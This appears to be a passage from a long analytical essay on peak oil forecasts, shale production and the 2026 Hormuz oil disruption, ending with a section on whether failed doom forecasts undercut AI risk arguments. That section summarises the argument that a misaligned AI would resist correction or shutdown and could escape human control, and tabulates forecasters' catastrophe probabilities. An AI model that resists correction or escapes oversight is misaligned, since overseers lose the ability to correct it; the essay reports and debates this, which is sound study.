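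Output rose faster than it later fell in 67 of the 74 regions. The median growth rate was 7.8 percent a year, and the median decline was 2.6 percent. If output followed those two rates exactly, the oil produced before the peak would equal about 13 years of peak output, and the oil produced afterwards about 38 years. The peak would come when only a quarter of U had been produced. For a given total, an uneven curve like this peaks earlier than Hubbert's but declines more gently.

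The US production curve is more symmetrical than those of most regions, so Hubbert had chosen a favourable case. Brandt also found that a region's size explained less than 4 percent of the variation in how well the bell curve fitted, which does not support the common belief that the curve fits large regions better because local irregularities cancel out. Producers in different places respond to the same prices, wars and recessions, so irregularities in their output often coincide.

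These results describe how well each shape fits past production. Brandt did not test whether anyone could have used the curves to predict a peak, and he thought simple symmetrical models might still be better for forecasting, since nobody knows the rate of decline in advance.

### Output without demand

The logistic equation has no term for price or demand, so fitting it to production data means treating every slowdown as the result of a shrinking stock. Output also falls when people want less of a product, as happened with mercury. World oil production fell from about 66 million barrels a day in 1979 to about 57 million in 1983 because high prices and a recession reduced demand. A forecaster who fitted a curve in 1983 could have mistaken 1979 for the final peak, but production passed its 1979 level in the 1990s.

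Producers can also hold oil back, as OPEC's members did for much of the period that later forecasters studied. Brandt classed Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and the former Soviet Union as borderline cases that barely fitted any of his models. The borderline cases and the sixteen regions he excluded together supplied 36 percent of the world's oil in 2004. The method was therefore least reliable for some of the producers that mattered most to a world forecast.

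Kaufmann and other economists tried to repair the curve by adding prices, costs and regulations to the equation. The new models fitted the history of American oil production much better. But forecasting with them requires predicting prices and policies decades ahead, which is at least as hard as estimating U.

### The case for the curve

Defenders of the method point out that oil output in many regions peaked and then fell, and that better technology could not reverse the decline for decades. In the contiguous United States, output fell by more than half after 1970, although companies tried almost every new technique. The North Sea, which companies developed with much better equipment, peaked in 1999 and then declined rapidly. Resilience's *A Tale of Four Predictions* presents the two cases as evidence against the hope that technology would keep world output rising for several more decades.

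Production also peaks for a physical reason. About 100 of the world's roughly 70,000 oilfields supplied half of all crude oil when Sorrell and colleagues wrote. Explorers tend to find the largest fields early because they cover more ground. As these fields decline, companies need more and more small ones to replace them. If each field's output rises and falls in a simple triangle, and companies find the largest fields first, the region's total output roughly follows a bell curve.

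Oil must be discovered before it can be produced, so a peak in discoveries gives some warning of a peak in production. World discoveries peaked in the 1960s, and since the 1980s people have generally used more oil each year than explorers have found. But the delay between the two peaks varies by region, so the date of the discovery peak doesn't determine the date of the production peak. Comparing old discoveries with recent ones also exaggerates the decline, because companies have had decades to raise their estimates of the old fields. Lynch likened this to comparing mature orchards with newly planted saplings and concluding that trees are getting smaller.

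Sorrell and colleagues concluded that most regions peaked well before the halfway point. A study of 18 countries past their peak seems to confirm the halfway rule, since it found that decline had begun, on average, when they had produced 54 percent of their estimated U. But the study used estimates made after the peak, when much less was uncertain, and those estimates may still rise, which would lower the percentage.

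Despite their criticism of curve fitting, they thought that a peak in conventional oil was likely before 2030 and that there was a significant risk of one before 2020. They relied mainly on the state of existing fields. Output from all the fields then in production was falling by at least 4 percent a year, so companies had to add about 3 million barrels a day of new capacity every year to keep total output level. Their forecast left out oil sands, shale oil and fuels made from coal, gas or plants. If companies developed these alternatives quickly enough, the total supply of liquid fuel could keep growing after conventional oil peaked.

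## Oil supply and demand since the peak forecasts

Most peak oil forecasts were about conventional crude, the oil that flows through porous rock into an ordinary well, and its output stopped growing at roughly the time they gave. In 2010, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of oil-importing countries, wrote that conventional crude had peaked at about 70 million barrels a day in 2006. With later data, the agency moved the peak to 2008 and reported that output had since fallen by about 2.5 million barrels a day. Yet world use of all liquid fuels grew by a quarter, from about 84 million barrels a day in 2005 to 105 million in 2025. Most of the increase came from shale oil, oil sands and natural gas liquids, which the forecasters had left out or expected to grow slowly.

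### Two price rises

Between 2005 and 2008, world supply hardly grew while demand rose quickly, especially in China. Brent, the North Sea crude used as a benchmark for world prices, averaged about $55 a barrel in 2005 and $97 in 2008, and briefly passed $140 that July. It fell below $40 at the end of the year, during the recession. From 2011 to mid-2014 it stayed near $110, as civil war in Libya and sanctions on Iran cut supply.

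Some peak oil writers had expected far higher prices. In 2005 Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker, bet that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010, in 2005 dollars. The columnist John Tierney and Rita Simon, Julian Simon's widow, took the bet. The average was about $71, and Simmons's estate paid. In the second half of 2014 the price halved because American output was growing fast and OPEC refused to cut its own.

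### How shale oil became reserves

Oil forms in shale, a fine-grained rock rich in organic matter. Some of it seeps out over millions of years and collects in porous rock, where conventional wells can reach it. Much of the rest stays in the shale or in dense rock next to it, where the pores are so poorly connected that the oil barely flows. A vertical well through a layer 30 metres thick passes through only 30 metres of rock, but a well that turns sideways can run through the same layer for three kilometres. The crew then pumps in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock along the well. The sand holds the cracks open so the oil can flow out.

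Geologists had long known where this rock was, and companies had drilled into the Bakken formation, beneath North Dakota and Montana, since the 1950s. In 1995 the U.S. Geological Survey estimated that existing technology could recover 151 million barrels of oil from the Bakken. It raised the estimate to 3.65 billion in 2008, 24 times as much, and in 2013 it estimated 7.4 billion for the Bakken and a neighbouring formation together. These estimates are not reserves, because they don't consider whether the oil would be profitable to extract. American crude reserves also rose, from about 21 billion barrels at the end of 2008 to about 46 billion at the end of 2023, although companies extracted some 50 billion barrels in between.

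| Year | US crude output, million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 9.6 |
| 2008 | 5.0 |
| 2025 | 13.6 to 13.7, a record |
| 2026, forecast | 13.85 |
| 2027, forecast | 14.3 |

Both figures for 2025 come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The lower one, 13.59 million, is from its annual series, according to Rigzone's *EIA Raises USA Oil Production Forecast for 2026, 2027* (2026). The higher figure and both forecasts are from its November 2026 outlook, as reported in Trend's *Global oil production to rise to 80.87M barrels in 2027* (2026).

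The US government helped to develop shale gas extraction before it was profitable. After the gas shortages of the 1970s, it spent roughly $90 million on a research programme that included one of the first horizontal shale wells with several fractures, in West Virginia in 1986. Government laboratories also helped engineers to locate fractures from the tiny earthquakes they cause, and from 1980 Congress gave producers a tax credit for shale gas. Private companies later made extraction profitable. Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, needed nearly two decades of costly trials near Fort Worth before its engineers found a cheap fracturing fluid that worked, in the late 1990s. Devon Energy bought Mitchell in 2002 and combined its method with horizontal drilling.

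All of this work was aimed at gas. When gas prices collapsed in 2008 and 2009 and oil prices recovered, drillers moved their rigs to oil. High oil prices from 2011 to 2014 paid for the expensive early wells from which they learned.

Cheap credit also helped shale oil production grow, since the Federal Reserve held interest rates near zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2020 that American shale companies had spent about $300 billion more than they took in since 2010, and it counted more than 190 bankruptcies. Investors therefore covered part of the cost of production, and the low prices after 2014 made shale oil look cheaper than it was. Most of the companies have earned more than they spent since about 2021, so the industry did not permanently depend on investors to cover its losses.

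Oil sands and natural gas liquids also added to supply as shale production grew. At the end of 2002 Oil & Gas Journal raised its figure for Canada's reserves from about 5 billion barrels to 180 billion by counting Alberta's oil sands, a mixture of sand and tar-like oil that companies mine or melt out with steam. Output from the oil sands has since roughly quadrupled, to well over 3 million barrels a day. American production of natural gas liquids, such as propane and ethane, which come out of gas wells, rose from under 2 million barrels a day in 2008 to about 7 million, mainly as a by-product of the shale boom.

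### The peak oil school's reply

Peak oil writers accept that total output has risen, but say they were right about the oil they studied. They argue that conventional crude did level off, and that the world has replaced it with fuels that take more money and energy to produce and come from shale wells that will soon run dry.

Conventional oil production did level off, and a peak in 2006 or 2008 is close to the date Campbell and Laherrère gave for it in their 1998 article. But they also expected a decline, and the fall the IEA reported amounts to less than half a percent a year. Part of that fall was deliberate, because OPEC and its allies held back production for much of the period to support prices.

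Whether oil has become cheaper depends on the starting point. In 2025 dollars, Brent crude averaged $69 a barrel in 2025, compared with about $90 in 2005, the year of the supposed peak, and about $40 in the 1990s. Prices have not returned to the 1990s level for any length of time, which supports the title of the 1998 article, "The End of Cheap Oil," though not its forecast.

The argument about energy starts from the energy return, E, the units of energy that producers obtain for each unit they spend. The share left for everyone else is:

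net share = 1 − 1/E

The energy return on oil is the energy produced divided by the energy used to produce it. If this ratio falls from 20 to 10, the share of energy left after production falls only from 95 to 90 percent, but if it falls from 5 to 2, the share falls from 80 to 50 percent. Many estimates for oil sands are around 5, while engineering studies of shale oil from the Bakken have found returns well above 10.

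Suppose that the average energy return on all liquid fuels was 20 in 2005 and had halved by 2025. Net supply would still have risen from about 80 to 94.5 million barrels a day, or 18 percent. The average return would have had to fall to about 4 to cancel the whole increase. In the peak oil school's favour, world population also grew by about a quarter, so on these assumptions net supply per person fell by about 5 percent. A barrel of natural gas liquids also contains only about two-thirds as much energy as a barrel of crude, so counting barrels overstates the growth. The energy needed to produce a barrel of oil has probably risen, but not by enough to cause the decline that the peak oil school predicted.

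Output from shale wells declines fast. The IEA estimated in 2025 that if all investment in shale stopped, output would fall by more than 35 percent within a year. The United States produces about 9 million barrels of shale oil a day, so companies must add roughly 3 million barrels a day of new production each year to keep output level. That is about as much as the whole world needed to add when Sorrell and colleagues wrote in 2009. In 2013 the Canadian geologist David Hughes concluded from such figures that American shale oil would peak in about 2017 and then drop quickly. Production kept growing because companies drilled longer wells and fractured them more thoroughly. According to Rigzone's *EIA Sees USA Crude Oil Production Dropping in 2026, 2027* (2026), output reached a record in 2025 even though 13 percent fewer rigs were drilling for oil at the end of the year than at the start.

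This does not show that shale can keep growing. In January 2026 the EIA expected low prices to reduce drilling and American output to slip to 13.25 million barrels a day in 2027. Its November forecast for 2027 is more than a million barrels a day higher, and the main change in between was the price. In its 2025 long-term outlook, the EIA projected that output would peak at about 14 million barrels a day around 2027 and fall to about 11 million by 2050. The peak oil school may therefore be right that shale has only postponed the American decline, though by several decades from 1970.

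### From a peak in supply to a peak in demand

Since the 2010s, many forecasters have expected world oil output to peak because demand will fall. Price is the best way to distinguish such a peak from one caused by geological limits on supply. When geology is the limit, output stops growing while prices are high and producers are pumping all they can, whereas when demand falls first, it stops growing while prices are low and wells are idle.

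Cars matter most to oil demand, because road transport uses about 45 percent of the world's oil. Electric cars rose from 5 percent of new car sales in 2020 to 25 percent in 2025, according to Bousso's *IEA’s bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump* (2025). For several years the IEA projected that oil demand would stop growing by about 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook 2025* brought back an older scenario in which demand rises until mid-century. The IEA's *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy* (2025) stresses that none of the agency's scenarios is a forecast.

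| Scenario | What it assumes | World oil demand, million barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| Current Policies, 2025 edition | Only policies already in force; new technology spreads slowly | 105 in 2035, 113 in 2050 |
| Stated Policies, 2025 edition | Also policies that governments have proposed but not yet adopted | Levels off at about 102 around 2030 |
| Stated Policies, 2026 edition | The same, updated | About 103 in 2030, just over 101 in 2035 |
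| Additional Response Case, 2026 edition | Governments speed up electrification and efficiency because of the Hormuz crisis | 97 in 2035, 85 in 2050 |

The outlooks use a narrower count than the IEA's monthly reports and put demand in 2024 at 100 million barrels a day. S&P Global's *IEA sees global oil demand rising until 2050 under current policies* (2025) gives the Current Policies figures. The 2026 figures come from Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026) and, for 2030, from Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026).

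The two scenarios of 2025 differ partly in how fast drivers switch to electric cars. These reach about 40 percent of new sales by 2035 in Current Policies and 50 percent in Stated Policies, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *IEA*. Bousso objects that Current Policies keeps their share at about 15 percent in countries such as the United States and India, even as the cars get cheaper. He also finds the scenario inconsistent, because rising petrol use would require new refineries. Companies would build these only if oil prices stayed high, but high prices would push drivers towards electric cars.

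Others thought the older scenario was overdue. In *The return of realism in global oil forecasts*, Sieminski and a former head of the IEA's oil division welcomed the new edition as a major recalibration. The US government had also been pressing for one. Its energy secretary had called earlier IEA projections nonsense and threatened to reconsider the country's relationship with the agency, though the IEA denied that political pressure caused the change.

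A peak in demand is thus as uncertain as the peak in supply once was. The scenarios differ by 28 million barrels a day in 2050, nearly all because of different assumptions about what governments and buyers will do. Even if demand levelled off, oil companies would have to keep investing because output from old fields keeps declining. In 2025 the IEA estimated that the world needed new projects producing 25 million barrels a day within ten years to keep the market balanced.

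### The Hormuz disruption of 2026

Before 2026, about 20 million barrels of oil a day, a fifth of the world's supply, left the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz. The Iran war began in late February 2026, and attacks on shipping closed the strait to most tankers. Gulf producers had nowhere to store their oil, so they shut wells. By April the affected countries were producing 14.4 million barrels a day less than before the war, and world supply had fallen by 12.8 million barrels a day since February, according to IEA figures in Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA* (2026). By November the Gulf had lost a total of 2.8 billion barrels, about 27 days of world consumption.

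The IEA's monthly reports allow a rough estimate of how the world coped. The periods in the table differ slightly, so the parts may not add up exactly.

| March to September 2026 | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Average fall in world supply from a year earlier | 8 |
| Lower consumption (April to September) | 4.4 |
| Oil taken from storage (to the end of August) | 2.8 |
| Surplus that existed before the war | A little over 1 |

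The loss in supply is from The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026), and the fall in consumption is from WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency. Hindustan Times' *U.S.-Iran Escalation to Delay Oil Flow Recovery Into Next Year, IEA Says* (2026) gives the other two figures.

People absorbed more than half of the lost supply by using less oil, and stocks covered about a third. IEA members agreed in March to release 400 million barrels from emergency reserves, the largest such release ever, and about 330 million had reached the market by November, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Erstmals wird weltweit mehr gekühlt als geheizt* (2026). Libnanews' *Oil* (2026) reports that world stocks have fallen by 462 million barrels since the war began and that stocks on land are at their lowest since at least 2016.

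Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates limited the loss by using existing pipelines to ports outside the strait. Exports from those ports rose from 4.1 million barrels a day in February to 7.8 million in June, before attacks in the Red Sea cut them to 5.5 million in August. New production offset much less of the loss. The United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina and Guyana should together add 1.6 million barrels a day in 2026, according to Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (2026), and some of that came from projects that companies had begun years before. American crude output is likely to grow by only about 0.2 million. Even shale needs several months to respond to a higher price, as the EIA notes in Rigzone's *USA Oil Output Expected to Average 14MM Bpd in 2027* (2026).

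Prices rose less than the size of the loss might suggest. Biller's *Global oil stocks deplete at record pace as supply losses mount* reports that by May, benchmark prices had swung between $144 a barrel and less than $100. North Sea crude reached $136 again in early October and fell to about $93 by mid-November. According to WAM, the EIA expects Brent to average $97 for the year, 41 percent more than in 2025. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for February forecast that demand would grow by 850,000 barrels a day in 2026, but the agency now expects it to fall by 2.7 million. These figures imply a price elasticity of demand of about −0.1, which is typical of the short run. The estimate is rough because some buyers could not get fuel at any price and others faced government restrictions.

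Forecasters were slow to see how far consumption would drop. In May, the IEA predicted a fall of 0.4 million barrels a day for the year. It raised that figure to 1.1 million in June, 1.6 million in August and 2.5 million in September. It had repeatedly assumed that the strait would soon reopen, so its error came mostly from misjudging the war and only partly from misjudging how consumers behave.

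Much of the adjustment came through hardship. Airlines cut flights after the price of jet fuel nearly tripled, and petrochemical plants ran short of raw material. Households in poorer countries lost the bottled gas they cook with, and the crisis also interrupted fertiliser supplies. Importing countries will spend about $1.6 trillion on oil and gas in 2026, a quarter more than the year before, and in November diesel in Europe still cost 77 percent more than before the war. Most of the users who went without will go back to oil when they can, since the IEA expects petrochemical raw materials and bottled gas to make up about 80 percent of the recovery in demand in 2027.

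Demand for road fuel may not recover as fully, because drivers and governments have started to replace it. Twenty-five countries have announced new electrification policies since February. According to S&P Global (2026), electric car sales in the first quarter were 65 percent higher than a year earlier in India and 150 percent higher in South Korea. The war had lasted only about a month by the end of that quarter, so those increases must have begun mostly for other reasons.

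In the IEA's Additional Response Case, faster electrification, efficiency gains and fuel switching lower oil demand in 2035 by 4.4 million barrels a day compared with Stated Policies. Electric vehicles alone displace more than 11 million barrels a day. In a separate case in which the Strait of Hormuz stays dangerous for years, new pipelines, other suppliers and lower demand reduce the oil the world needs to ship through it to 8.5 million barrels a day in 2030 and under 2 million in 2035, according to Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026). Both scenarios depend on governments keeping up their efforts after prices fall.

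In the middle of 2026, people cut their oil use within months by 4.4 million barrels a day, the same amount that better technology might save by 2035. They could cut back that quickly only by going without, because replacing cars and boilers takes about a decade. This supports the argument Hirsch and colleagues made in 2005 that preparation for a peak must begin more than ten years ahead. Stocks could not have filled the gap for that long, since even a billion barrels would run out in a year if drawn down at 2.8 million barrels a day.

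The oil missing from the market during the crisis was still in the ground and the wells still worked, so the crisis did not test whether oil was about to peak. The EIA estimated that Middle Eastern countries had 10.9 million barrels a day of crude production shut down in May, but only 2.5 million in October. World supply grew by 5.3 million barrels a day between August and October, after more tankers could get through. Depletion would reduce output far more slowly than the war did, leaving more time to respond, but a ceasefire could not reverse it.

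## Whether the failed forecasts count against AI risk arguments

People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe often cite the famine, mineral and oil forecasts. The arguments they are answering usually go as follows. AI companies are trying to build systems that do intellectual work better than people. Nobody has a method that reliably gives such a system the goals its developers intend. A system with other goals would have a reason to resist correction, because it could not achieve those goals if people switched it off. If AI also takes over the research that improves AI (recursive self-improvement), its abilities could grow too fast for people to notice and fix a mistake. The result could be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

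### What the critics infer

Archie McKenzie drew the most direct comparison in Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). He set Ehrlich's words beside those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who had just written in *Time* that building superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. McKenzie inferred that Yudkowsky would turn out to be "just as wrong as Ehrlich". He also made two technical objections. Yudkowsky compares people fighting a superior AI to a child playing a chess engine, and McKenzie replied that chess has fixed rules and a computer can practise it against itself millions of times. He also objected that Yudkowsky assumes extra intelligence keeps bringing large gains. Neither objection depends on whether Ehrlich was wrong.

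James Lewis, of the Washington think tank CSIS, was more dismissive. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he called the existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact" and the latest in a series of panics that had all proved wrong, including the population bomb and peak oil. He also listed a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. Lewis counted this as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million people, but that figure includes only the deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was closer to the truth than anyone who expected no pandemic. Lewis did accept that nuclear war had been a real existential threat.

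Ben Landau-Taylor made a more careful version of the argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He finds the same sequence in fears of aerial bombing, nuclear war, overpopulation, resource depletion and AI. Thinkers first argue, often correctly, that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then argue on weaker grounds that this will happen within a decade or two, and journalists, activists and novelists drop the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years, the public loses interest. Landau-Taylor concludes that readers should demand an argument for every step, especially the one from "possible" to "soon". He thinks people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he does not conclude that AI is safe.

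Newspaper-style commentary in 2026 was cruder. After Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) printed his words above one of Ehrlich's famine forecasts. The editorial board wrote that it would be concerned if it had not heard countless such predictions before. It also quoted Carter's 1977 remark about using up the world's proven oil reserves, but left out his condition that demand keep growing by 5 percent a year.

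These writers combine three arguments. The first is that past forecasts of doom failed, so the forecast about AI will too. The second is that experts and officials believed the earlier forecasts, so their belief in this one is weak evidence. The third is that forecasters habitually leave out how people respond to danger.

### Past forecasts of doom failed

The blogger Scott Alexander answered a simple version of this argument on Astral Codex Ten in 2024, after someone had cited old fears about coffee as a reason not to worry about AI. He replied that for every needless panic there is a danger that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol or OxyContin. Anyone who cites the panics therefore has to show that they are more common than the neglected dangers, and Alexander doubted that anybody had done so. He admitted that his own side makes the same mistake. For example, the computer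 scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. That story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, which was already well known, but it is almost no evidence about superintelligence.

The critics' lists also can't show how often warnings fail, because they start from famous failures. A critic looking for failed warnings would find plenty even if nine in ten warnings came true. None of the lists includes the warnings about the northern cod or Hubbert's forecast of the American oil peak.

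A fair sample would be better evidence, but even a long run of failures would not justify Lewis's certainty. If s out of n randomly chosen warnings came true, a simple estimate of the chance that the next one will is Laplace's rule of succession:

chance = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, ten failed warnings and no successes give the next warning a 1/12 chance of being right, or about 8 percent, and fifty failures give about 2 percent. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The estimate after ten failures is not far below his. The rule treats all warnings as alike, though they differ, so these numbers only show how slowly failures build into strong evidence against the next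 warning.

The track record also depends on which warnings are counted. If the list contains only predictions of human extinction, anyone alive to check it will find that none came true, however dangerous the past was. Some predictions of mass death did come true, and Alexander gives the Second World War and AIDS as examples. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Landau-Taylor counts this as a failed apocalypse because civilisation survived. But the war began seven years later, and bombers destroyed whole cities. A government that had ignored Baldwin because earlier prophets were wrong would have made a terrible mistake.

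### Experts believed those forecasts too

The argument about belief is stronger. A president, congressional auditors and military planners all took an early oil shortage seriously, so prominent people's alarm about AI is not much evidence by itself. The same goes for the calm of other prominent people. Each depletion forecast had expert opponents with specific reasons, such as Adelman's point that reserves are a working inventory. A reader in the 1970s would have learned more by checking those reasons than by counting experts.

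Counting experts is especially misleading when they are not independent. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the people who fear extinction from AI are still a small community, and outsiders dispute many of their premises. Two of the most quoted are a married couple, Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, and Ajeya Cotra, of the research nonprofit METR. Ten people who read the same arguments and talk to one another provide much less evidence than ten who reached the same conclusion separately.

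Some critics also suspect that the AI risk warnings are advertising for AI companies. Wennerberg reports this view but presumes the researchers are sincere. Their sincerity is little evidence for or against the warnings, since Ehrlich believed his forecasts enough to bet money on them and lost.

A forecast deserves more weight when the forecaster is an expert in its subject. Ehrlich forecast harvests, but his research was on butterflies. Many of the people who warn about AI build or test it, so they probably understand their subject better than he understood farming. But this gives them no special knowledge of how governments, companies and the public will respond, and the depletion forecasters made some of their worst mistakes in predicting such responses.

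### Forecasters leave out responses

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert named this mistake sleepwalk bias, the tendency to assume that people will walk into a disaster without acting to prevent it. He suggests that people make this mistake because extending a trend is easier than working out what people will do to stop it, and because they confuse forecasts with conditional warnings. He adds that a prediction of disaster motivates people more than a warning that begins "if no action is taken", because everyone knows that some action will be taken. Forecasters may therefore predict disasters in the hope of prompting people to prevent them.

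The years-left table in *The Limits to Growth* is a good example of extending a trend. Other depletion forecasts fit Schubert's account less well. The Paddocks considered Borlaug's wheat but underestimated it, so a forecast that accounts for how people will respond to scarcity can still be wrong.

Schubert is cautious about applying his idea to existential risk. He treats the bias as one reason for less worry, which stronger reasons may outweigh, and he allows that people who study such risks may already have corrected for it, or overcorrected. Optimism can also defeat itself if it persuades people to stop working on a danger. He later added that people are more likely to sleepwalk when a disaster:

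- arrives too fast for anyone to react
- is uncertain or hard to observe
- seems less urgent than other concerns
- requires cooperation between rivals, or from people who would rather leave the cost to others
- is technically harder to prevent than anyone first thought

He gives AI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. He thinks that people's responses vary much more from one danger to another than forecasters usually assume, and that each risk therefore needs its own estimate.

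Scott Adams, the creator of the comic strip *Dilbert*, made the much stronger claim that people always find a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster they can see coming. His examples were Malthus's famine, nuclear war, the end of oil and the American national debt. Readers of Schubert's essay replied that the debt was still growing, and that the Soviet Union's peaceful end was hardly a planned escape from nuclear war because it had surprised almost everyone. Their counterexamples included the First World War, the *Titanic*, the 2008 financial crisis and climate change.

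The war came after about a month of crisis and the *Titanic* sank in under three hours, so neither refutes a claim about slow disasters. Climate change is a better counterexample, because scientists have warned of it for decades and the damage has begun. The northern cod fishery may be the clearest counterexample, since the warnings came years before it closed.

FreedomWorks' *The Future?* quotes Adams as saying that no climate model can predict human resourcefulness. If he is right, forecasts of doom deserve less trust, but nobody can predict that people will find solutions in time either.

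Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends that forecasters state what they assume about people's responses. Suppose two people agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 60 percent if governments and companies do little, and 5 percent if they respond strongly. One puts the chance of a strong response at 20 percent and the other at 90 percent, so their overall estimates of the risk are 49 percent and 10.5 percent. They differ only on how likely governments and companies are to respond strongly, but someone who saw just the overall estimates might think they disagreed about AI itself.

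One reader of the essay pointed out that a forecast can be accurate even if it changes people's behaviour. Suppose the risk is 50 percent if forecasters announce no danger, and falls by 0.4 percentage points for every point of risk they announce. A forecast of 50 percent would then be wrong, because the risk would drop to 30 percent, while a forecast of about 36 percent would be right. Finding that number requires knowing how strongly people will respond, which the famine forecasters misjudged.

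### An AI timeline model compared with World3

Recht (2026), a computer scientist who teaches a seminar on forecasting, argues in *The Doom Franchise* that World3 added charts and numbers to the population alarm of the 1970s, as *AI 2027* now does to fears about AI. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027 and, in one ending, kills nearly everyone. Recht says the modellers in both cases extend an exponential curve until it ends in disaster.

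The group behind the scenario has since built a formal model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It gives dates for milestones such as the automated coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The modellers rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They choose the horizon an automated coder would need and estimate when AI will reach it. In the model, progress then speeds up as AI does more of the research.

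Without that speed-up, the calculation is short. If the horizon is now h, the target is H and the horizon doubles every d months, the wait is:

t = d·log₂(H / h)

If the current horizon is one hour and the target is three working years, or about 6,000 hours, a doubling time of 5.5 months gives a wait of 69 months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimate of the doubling time to about 4 months, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut his target to one year. With both changes, the wait in this example falls to 44 months. The faster doubling alone would save about 19 months, and the lower target alone about 9. As in the years-left formula, the size of the stock or target has a modest effect compared with the growth rate.

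The group's dates have moved in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 as the single likeliest year; medians from 2028 to 2032 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | Even chance before 2029 |
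| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (all the forecasters) | 2027 |

The date for superintelligence comes from The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In November 2025, Kokotajlo moved his dates later, and Marcus declared in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027. Within a year, the forecasters had returned to 2027 for their own milestone. Peak oil dates mostly moved later as each one approached. Forecasts that move in both directions are a better sign, because this suggests that the forecasters are responding to evidence, but changes this large within a year also mean that nobody should rely on the current date.

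The latest change followed a METR report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated the company's AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI itself. They calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4 percent, even in their most aggressive forecast.

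Lifland and colleagues openly discuss why their model was wrong. One of their new methods keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. Its median date for a superhuman AI researcher, one that could replace a company's human researchers, is February 2027. This method has the same weakness as the Cologne group's refitting of World3, because the data the model failed to predict now determine its forecast. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several also depend on what Anthropic reports about itself.

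The Sussex critics could rerun World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, but outsiders can't check the most important evidence about AI risk. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted key data as commercially sensitive.

Ramez Naam makes the best empirical objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real research because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while research is messier. Herrington had the same problem in choosing a proxy for pollution. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own work, Naam finds that AI completes much shorter tasks at those companies than the forecasts imply. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 percent success also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI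 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less, so he and METR could both be right about different companies.

The comparison with World3 fails in two respects. World3 simulates the collapse, while the AI Futures model forecasts only when capable machines will arrive. Whether those machines would be dangerous is a separate question, which the accuracy of the date would not settle. The depletion forecasters also underestimated technological progress, whereas an AI timeline forecast comes true only if technology keeps advancing quickly. Recht himself calls the AI scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", because companies are spending vast sums to make them happen. If so, the forecasts of capability may be partly self-fulfilling.

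### Probabilities and conditions

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz shares the alarm but thinks the AI Futures Project has moved its dates too far. He warns that small changes in an exponential can shift a date dramatically. His forecast is one of several in the table with a stated probability.

| Forecast | Probability | Period | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI able to automate all white-collar work (Lifland and colleagues) | 35 to 65% | Before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
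| Superhuman AI researcher (Mowshowitz) | Somewhat under 50% | In 2027 | Later if companies or governments limit progress |
| Death, enslavement or severe disruption because of misaligned AI (Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher) | Maybe 20% | Within a year | None quoted |
| AI kills everyone (Hubinger) | Over 10% | Within ten years | None quoted |
| A disaster that kills very many people, or the overthrow of the government (Christiano) | "A reasonable chance" | Within six months | None quoted |
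| AI kills everyone (Yudkowsky) | The most likely result | No date | If someone builds superhuman AI |

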